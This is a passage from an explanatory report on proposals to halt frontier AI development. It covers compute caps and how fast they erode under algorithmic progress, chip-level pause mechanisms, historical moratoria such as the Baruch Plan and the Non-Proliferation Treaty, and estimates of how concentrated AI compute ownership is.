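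Large AI facilities are fairly easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100 chips, though 100 is still six times the limit. They also assume that running existing models is fairly safe, which was more plausible in August 2025. After the break-ins of 2026, inspectors would probably have to monitor what those models were doing, which the drafters expect to be much harder than detecting a new training run.

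Besides machines, the draft restricts research into much more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track the jobs of people who used to work on restricted topics, and could place auditors inside some organizations.

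This seems feasible to the drafters because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. The more of these people officials included, the more the system would resemble general surveillance of computer scientists. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also temporarily add restricted topics before the council had agreed.

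Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They note that governments already conduct surveillance and restrict nuclear research. They suggest narrow mandates, public reporting and control by several countries.

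The comparison is persuasive if somebody is likely to build an aligned superintelligence soon. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly and remain a fairly ordinary technology would see the surveillance as a large sacrifice to prevent something that was not going to happen. Carlsmith takes superintelligence seriously, but he still worries much more about monitoring research than about monitoring chips. He thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was running a secret project would be "extremely scary in itself".

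### How small the monitored machines would become

Governments cannot avoid this problem by watching only the chips, because better algorithms let people train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. To hold capability constant, a cap that starts at 10^24 operations would have to fall to

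10^24 / 2^(t/8)

after t months. Three years contain four and a half halvings, and 2^4.5 is about 22.6, so the cap would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10^22.

The drafters calculate that sixteen H100s running at half their full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. They are willing to leave clusters of that size unmonitored because few people would wait so long. After three years of algorithmic progress, the same sixteen chips could train an equally capable model in about a month. To restore the two-year wait, inspectors would have to monitor anything more powerful than 0.7 of an H100. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so that limit would equal about two to seven home computers.

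The eight-month figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues round the same research to a threefold fall each year. The results after three years are:

| How fast the compute needed falls | Cap that holds capability constant | Time sixteen H100s need to reach it | Largest cluster that still needs two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 5 months | 7 × 10^21 | 5 days | 0.1 of an H100 |
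| Falls threefold each year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| Halves every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^22 | 32 days | 0.7 of an H100 |
| Halves every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months | 2.7 H100s |

In the first row, the cap would fall below 10^22, the level under which the draft lets anyone train a model without telling the authorities. In the last row, inspectors would still have to look for clusters of three chips.

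These calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at their old pace, which the research restrictions would slow. If progress fell to a quarter of its former speed, the cap would need to fall only to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, and it would take almost eighteen years to reach 10^22. Governments that police research less would therefore need to police small computers more, and vice versa.

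A safety margin would also delay the need to lower the cap. The drafters chose 10^24 because they believe it is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. If the danger started at 10^25 with today's algorithms, the cap could stay at 10^24 for about 27 months. But algorithmic progress is not always steady. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery during a halt could use up most of the margin at once, perhaps before inspectors had heard of it.

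### Who approves the next step

Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He uses "capability restraint" to mean any steering or limiting of AI development for safety, from one company slowing down to a worldwide ban. He distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough.

A plan that only stops development does not require anyone to decide who may build AI. Carlsmith still thinks it is a mistake to leave out a process for approving projects. He doubts that a worldwide stop could last for decades, and if it began to fail, governments would need a way to let careful projects proceed before careless ones overtook them. He would rather have safety standards for each new level of capability than one long pause followed by an unrestricted race.

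Even during a halt, some organizations might need special permission to use powerful AI for alignment research. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of this research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. That would require capable models and a great deal of compute, so the organizations with permission would hold much of the most powerful AI still in use.

Within one country, requiring approval for new AI models need not concentrate much power. A company could show a regulator evidence that its next model was safe, and the regulator could approve it without building any AI or passing the company's secrets to a competitor. Carlsmith compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but does not make them. Amodei's proposed speed limits in US law would be domestic rules of this general kind.

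The same arrangement works less well between rival states. Suppose the United States wanted to train a new model and had to convince an international agency that the model was safe. The agency's experts might need to see the training methods. If some of those experts were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the US government would expect the methods to reach Beijing. It would also suspect that China had a hidden project ready to use them. Sharing the methods could then speed up the secret development that the agency was supposed to prevent.

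Each way around this has a cost:

- Countries could share all their methods, but the leader would have to give up its lead.
- They could merge their work into one project, but then the same body would both approve the most powerful AI and control it.
- One country or alliance could become strong enough to impose its decisions on everyone else, which is the outcome that worries Carlsmith most.
- They could approve nothing, and hope that the stop lasted until someone thought of a better arrangement.

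The draft agreement mostly takes the last approach. American and Chinese inspectors would read the code for medium-sized training runs, but developers could use only methods on an approved list, so there would be less to steal. Scher and colleagues include a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. The treaty might therefore postpone centralized development rather than prevent it.

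Miotti's consortium would centralize development from the start. In principle, this avoids the quarrel over secrets, because all the members would belong to the same project. But if training above the cap is too dangerous for anyone else, the consortium would need to explain convincingly why it can do it safely, and countries outside it would have little reason to trust the explanation. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues more generally that whoever ran a regime that controlled the world's compute would have great power.

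*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes limiting that power by giving states ways to shut the central organization down. They could monitor its work and use collective off-switches, and in extreme cases one state could intervene on its own. Many governments would then be able to stop the AI, but the central organization would still control its use. Unilateral intervention might amount to an attack on the facility, which a government would hesitate to order if it depended on the AI inside.

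### States that exempt themselves

Governments often exempt their own armed forces from rules they write for companies. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. He also expects that any safety law would by default exempt the military and the companies that work closely with it. A halt with that exemption would take advanced AI away from the public and leave it with the institutions best able to use it for a coup.

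In principle, the draft agreement avoids concentrating power because its limits on training bind the member states themselves. But it makes a concession for sensitive sites, which could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, since intelligence agencies may have large computers that have nothing to do with AI. The draft acknowledges that other members might find this unfair.

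The voting rules are a bigger weakness. The whole executive council must consent to an inspection of a suspicious site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The council's members can also amend the treaty by agreement. Nothing in the draft would stop the two countries from agreeing to resume development themselves while everyone else remained under the ban.

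Punishment would be just as unequal. If a state or other actor tried to build superintelligence, the treaty would allow members to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware, and other members would promise not to retaliate. This might work against a small country, but a strike on the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, so in practice the threat would apply mostly to everyone else.

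The reply depends on rivalry between the two powers, each of which would run its own intelligence effort and have a strong incentive to catch the other cheating. The treaty also provides asylum for whistleblowers, and scientists on a secret project might be frightened enough to report it. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would also have no reason to build it in secret. These safeguards work better against one country cheating alone than against two that had agreed to share the benefits.

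### Buterin's emergency cut

Buterin's design is meant to stop AI without letting anyone choose exceptions. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that needed signed permission every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of them refused, the chips would stop. The signatures would not name particular devices, so the signers could not switch off one company's chips and spare another's, or keep an army's data centre running while all the others shut down.

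Buterin would exempt consumer hardware. He wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which does not require reaching every laptop. A total ban would require what he calls "spy chips or kill switches" in people's computers and heavy pressure on small countries. He also expects the nuisance of going online once a week for a signature to discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

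In December 2025, when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building large AI data centres, Buterin answered that it would be better to prepare a "pause button", as Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. Development could then continue almost as before until an emergency came. Buterin also wanted any limits to distinguish the largest data centres from smaller and decentralized systems.

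If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, that requirement falls eightfold in two years. After a 90% cut, the remaining tenth could then do the work of 80% of the original compute, so the effect would have nearly worn off. After a 99% cut, the remaining hundredth could do the work of 8%. The 90% cut would therefore be useful for little longer than Buterin's one or two years, unless algorithmic research slowed down too.

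The scheme still gives each of the three signers great power, because any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. A signer could not use that power to build anything or favour a friend, which is an advantage over a licensing agency. But if hospitals, banks and power grids had come to depend on AI, even a threat to withhold a signature could extract large concessions.

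Nobody can use the button soon, either. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that developing controls secure enough to resist a state trying to cheat covertly would take two to five years. Existing chips would keep running unless someone found and modified them, and a military could avoid the cut by ordering its own chips without the component. Buterin's plan therefore still needs inspectors, though far fewer than a plan that monitors what every data centre is doing.

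### Why Carlsmith still wants the brakes

Carlsmith considers concentrated power one of the main reasons a halt might do more harm than good. He also worries that democracies could lose a lead to authoritarian countries. He still thinks governments and companies should work hard on "building the brakes", which would let them slow or stop AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it, but would not commit them to doing so.

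Part of his case is that rivals may be readier to cooperate than people assume. He gives an example in which a government believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose that it values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1 and a world its rival leads at v, and that going slowly together produces something halfway between the two. Rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. Going slowly together is worth

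0.9 × (1 + v) / 2

which is more than 0.5 whenever v is above about 0.11. Unless the government considers life under its rival nearly as bad as extinction, it should go slowly if it expects the rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush too, because letting the rival win is worth at most 0.4.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both governments can do well by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if it believes the other will. This matters for centralization because an agreement that suits both sides takes less force to maintain than one imposed by a dominant power. But the example depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is dangerous, because one that thought it was safe would rush to build it whatever its rival did.

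Carlsmith also expects a halt to be useful even if it can be enforced only for a while. He thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that the first years would help alignment research most. Longer halts need more intrusive enforcement. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for training every eight months, then after ten years sixteen H100s could match a training run of 10^24 operations in about half an hour, so a halt of that length would depend almost entirely on controlling research.

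This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who would use the halt to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. The plan would need the strictest controls for the longest time, so it also carries the greatest risk of the permanent restrictions that Matthew Barnett described in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*.

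A company that stops on its own needs no inspectors and gains no authority over anyone, so a voluntary halt concentrates little power. Carlsmith describes two forms of this. The leading company can use its lead to do safety work, or a company can drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use. But the leading company has only as much time as its lead allows, and a company that drops out cannot stop the ones that remain.

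## What past moratoria and controls did to power

Governments and scientists have stopped or restricted powerful technologies before, and both sides of the AI dispute cite the results. Seven cases come up often, involving bombs, genes, reactors, computer code and railways. They differ most in who was allowed to continue the work.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the report's plan, a UN Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all nuclear work with military uses, while countries could still run power stations. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic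 balance", so that its collapse would not leave one state with all of them.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the offer, and Baruch made it tougher. He removed the Security Council veto over punishing violators and returned most mining to private companies. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was running, but the Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its uranium at the start. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay written for the AI debate, calls the later American disarmament offered in return a "pinky promise". Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what they wanted and then walk out. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their secret research and their secret uranium supplies, and that the plan required them to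 show both first.

The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite bias. It proposed that all countries destroy their bombs within three months, that each punish its own violators, and that the veto stay. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

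Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson is that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead, though the Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if it had been fairer. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the plan's failure "overdetermined". Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to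 an oxcart.

The plan also depended on uranium being scarce. Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than people had believed, so controlling the mines was no longer workable. A halt that relies on the scarcity of AI chips runs a similar risk.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was given a much narrower role than the authority Oppenheimer had proposed. It inspects nuclear material but does not own the mines or plants. Its inspections became the basis of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accepted that some states had the bomb and aimed to stop others from getting it.

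The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested a little over two years before that date, while India first tested in 1974 and did not qualify. States without weapons must accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material, but the five recognized nuclear states need not. In exchange, the five promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, without a deadline. Each of them can also block any amendment. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and when its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without weapons lost their best opportunity to bargain.

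Hamidi argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's legal distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states makes some countries' weapons legitimate and others' not. Critics call this "nuclear apartheid". India has always refused to join the treaty for much the same reason, according to the Stimson Center's *India and NPT after 50 years* (2018).

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the US think tank CSIS, finds that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. It is unclear how much of this is due to the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that statistical studies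 disagree. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries that never wanted a bomb had the least to lose by signing.

The five have kept their side of the bargain poorly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty.

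Nuclear nonproliferation is the best historical support for the fear that a halt to AI development would freeze the existing balance of power. But countries without the bomb also benefited, because most of their neighbours don't have it either. A world with 25 nuclear powers would have been more equal but probably not safer.

### Biologists who stopped themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumours might escape from a laboratory. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

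About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months and hardly changed who could do the research. Its main political effect was to keep biologists in charge of their own field. Congress considered several bills to regulate the work in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Critics objected that the organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference had limited the discussion to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

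Bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries have since made it illegal. The UN agreed only on a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has shown that they cloned a person.

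Governments enforced bans on human cloning without monitoring every fertility clinic, which should encourage supporters of a halt to AI development. But the temptation to clone people was weak. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, and few parents would accept those odds. No army or large company wanted cloned people, so the bans took little power from anyone.

### Germany's three months

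People who fear that an AI pause would never end often point to Germany. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months a recent decision to let Germany's reactors run longer. The authorities took the seven oldest reactors off the grid. That summer parliament voted to close those seven and an eighth that was already idle, and to shut the remaining nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, slightly late because of an energy crisis.

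Germany's temporary moratorium did become permanent, but an earlier government had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium therefore returned the country to a policy that already had a large movement behind it. An AI pause might be more likely to last in a country with a similar movement than in one where a single accident had briefly frightened people.

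Germany's power companies lost the most, but they had some protection. The courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it shut the Biblis plant during the nuclear moratorium, and in 2021 the federal government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion over the nuclear phase-out. The Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, gained their first state premiership after an election held less than two weeks into the moratorium.

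### Encryption as a weapon

For decades the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, strongly influenced who got one. In the early 1990s, companies could usually export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying possible values on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit keys that the government began to allow at the end of 1996 were 65,536 times harder to break this way. But in 1998 a purpose-built machine broke one in under three days. The limit, like a compute threshold for AI, went out of date because technology kept improving.

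Export controls also failed to contain the code itself. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally take overseas and scan.

The US government lifted most of its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and some American judges had begun to treat code as protected speech. The change helped software companies and their customers but hurt the intelligence agencies. Many web servers still supported the weak encryption made for export, however, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

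### A regulator and its railways

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railways charged them unfairly and gave secret discounts to large customers. The commission supervised prices but did not stop anyone from running trains. From 1906 it could also set maximum rates.

In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". His letter is often cited as evidence of regulatory capture. In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko went further and argued that railways had wanted federal regulation because their own price-fixing agreements kept collapsing.

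Other historians dispute this. The 1887 law banned one of the main kinds of price-fixing agreement, and many railway managers opposed it. Albro Martin argued in 1971 that the commission was so hostile to the railways before the First World War that it refused to let them raise prices, which left them short of investment. Some scholars see the law as a compromise that gave small customers much of what they wanted, and think the railways captured the commission later, if at all.

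The evidence is clearer for trucking, which Congress put under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935. A new company had to show that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object. Permits became valuable property, and established trucking firms and the industry's main union fought to keep the system until Congress dismantled much of it in 1980. The commission closed at the end of 1995.

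### Who gained and who lost

| Case | What stopped | Who enforced it | How long it lasted | How it ended | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Nothing; it would have ended national bomb programmes | A proposed UN authority | Never began | The Soviet Union blocked it | The US kept its monopoly until 1949, then an arms race followed |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | New nuclear-armed states | The IAEA, the Security Council and individual states | Since 1970 | Still in force | Five states kept a legal privilege |
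| **Recombinant DNA** | Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists themselves | About seven months | Safety rules replaced it | Biologists kept control of their field |
| **Human cloning** | Attempts to clone a person | National governments | Since the late 1990s | Still in force in dozens of countries | Very little |
| **German nuclear power** | Seven reactors at first, later all of them | Federal and state governments | Three months, then a twelve-year phase-out | The last reactors closed in 2023 | Power companies lost, the Greens gained |
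| **Encryption exports** | Sales of strong encryption abroad | The US government | Decades, until 2000 | Commerce, copying and lawsuits wore it down | Intelligence agencies lost, software firms and users gained |
| **Interstate Commerce Commission** | Unfair railway prices, later free entry into trucking | A federal commission | 1887 to 1995 | Congress deregulated and then abolished it | Disputed for railways; established truckers gained |

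Power became most concentrated where a rule let some continue and kept others out, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the trucking permits did. The biologists' moratorium and the cloning bans applied to everyone and shifted much less power. This difference gives only weak support to the distinction between licensing AI development and halting it for everyone, because little money or military strength was at stake in either biological case. In the nuclear case, where the stakes were high, the strongest countries agreed only to a treaty that exempted them.

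### How far the cases carry over to AI

Reactors are hard to hide, and a cloned child would eventually attract attention. Large data centres are also visible, but outsiders cannot see what work is being done inside them. Nuclear weapons were also hard to inspect until satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling let countries monitor each other from a distance. No similar instrument can yet detect from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model.

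In 1946, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been enough to control nuclear weapons. The companies building frontier AI are also few, which is encouraging, but private investors fund most of their work, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. The biologists asked to observe Paul Berg's 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments were more numerous, but they relied on the same grants and journals, so a scientist who ignored it risked their career. An AI company that ignores a voluntary pause may instead gain customers.

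Cloning bans lasted partly because few people wanted cloning, while encryption controls failed partly because nearly every online business wanted encryption. Commercial demand for AI looks much more like demand for encryption. Timing may also have helped Asilomar, which took place a year before the founding of Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA. Scientists with shares in such companies might have been slower to stop their research.

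*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) observes that nuclear controls restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry, and that export controls restrict transfers but not publication. Encryption could not be controlled this way because the published code was also the product. AI falls in between. A cap on training compute resembles a limit on enrichment, while a ban on publishing better training methods, or on sharing a model that people already have, is closer to the attempt to contain the encryption program PGP. Secrecy has a poor record even in military projects. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the wartime atomic bomb project, which concludes from Soviet spying that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project.

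An AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also be harder to negotiate than the original. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews think the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country able to strike back after any attack gains little from more bombs, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Leading states might therefore never feel secure enough to stop.

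### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which people had strong reasons to pursue a technology and held back. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the experiments needed first.
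- **Nuclear power.** Several countries have banned it or regulated it heavily, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Safety rules raised construction costs in the United States about tenfold.
- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

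The group concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulations support them. Regulators tend towards caution because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Restricting a technology's use also slows its development, because builders get less practice and costs stop falling. If AI worked the same way, a halt could last longer than we would expect from the money spent enforcing it.

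Norms can also break quickly. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until the editor of a major climate journal spoke up for it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI has had a large research community for decades, so anyone trying to establish a taboo would have to persuade researchers to abandon their careers.

AI Impacts's biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone had much incentive to pursue the technology. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them, and the benefits of cleaner air from nuclear power go to everybody. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for their product. Also, if a country builds half as many reactors, the danger falls roughly in proportion, but a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. AI restraint that worked as well as nuclear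 restraint could therefore still fail.

### The selection problem

Successful restraint leaves less of a record than a ban that collapses, which produces court cases and angry memoirs. A technology that nobody built has no products, companies or museum, and few historians write about it.

Remembering failures more often than successes can badly distort the record. Suppose societies tried to hold back 50 technologies and succeeded with 40. If people remember one in ten of the successes and nine in ten of the failures, they will recall four successes and nine failures. Restraint would seem to have worked 31% of the time, when it worked 80%.

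The way cases are found also introduces bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and it looks specifically for restraint, so it can help explain how restraint works but cannot show how often it succeeds. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists more than a dozen plausible cases that the group had not investigated by late 2023, including airships and genetically modified crops. Some of these technologies may simply not have been worth having. The better-known cases are no more representative, because campaigners and their opponents each cite the ones that suit them, such as cloning and Germany respectively.

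Hidden cheating leads to the opposite error, which is to judge a treaty too favourably. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989, so anyone who judged the treaty a few years earlier might have counted it as a success.

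## Measurements of concentration in AI

A halt could protect the leading AI companies or hold them back, depending partly on how large their lead is and whether it is growing. The companies publish little about this, so most available figures are estimates.

### Who owns and who uses the computing power

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25%, equivalent to about five million H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

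Epoch AI divides chipmakers' reported sales among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. The figures leave out smuggled chips and any computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but China would need millions to come close to the American companies' holdings.

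Ownership became more concentrated over two years in which no government imposed a pause. The ownership figures cannot show whether a pause would have slowed this trend by giving the biggest companies less reason to build, or sped it up by discouraging smaller investors.

Many AI developers own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta use much of their own capacity for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five best-equipped developers were using in December 2025:

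| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| **SpaceXAI** (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The OpenAI figure is among the more reliable, because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had and Epoch AI could convert that into a number of chips. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending was 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) acknowledges that the memo may be biased.

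These five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but that may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled each year, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration because nobody knows whether the two companies can keep growing so fast.

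### Chips and the factories that make them

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller competitors were winning customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. Shipments of Google's own AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Google already owns more AI compute than anyone else, so its success could concentrate chip ownership further even as it makes chip design more competitive.

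Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. The Taiwanese company TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025. Another research firm, Counterpoint Research, put it at 73% for the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones and cars, so they are a poor measure of concentration in the most advanced ones. TSMC also makes AI chips for AMD and Google, so customers who switch to either company from Nvidia still depend on the same factories.

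### What it costs to compete

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but it can be roughly estimated from the compute used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, though it labels the figure speculative. If H100 chips run at 40% of their full speed and rent for $2 an hour each, that training would cost about $700 million. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly $6 million under the same assumptions. The two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with 147.4 for Grok 4 and 146.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

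By these estimates, DeepSeek matched a model from five months earlier at less than a hundredth of the cost. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's achievement, because it leaves out salaries and experiments and because a follower can learn from what others have already tried. Still, it suggests that catching up to a frontier model costs far less than developing one first.

Leading AI development has become extremely expensive. Anthropic's computing power and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. These sums pay for much more than a single training run, since companies also need compute for research and for serving customers, but a newcomer would need money on that scale to overtake Anthropic.

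### Revenue and use

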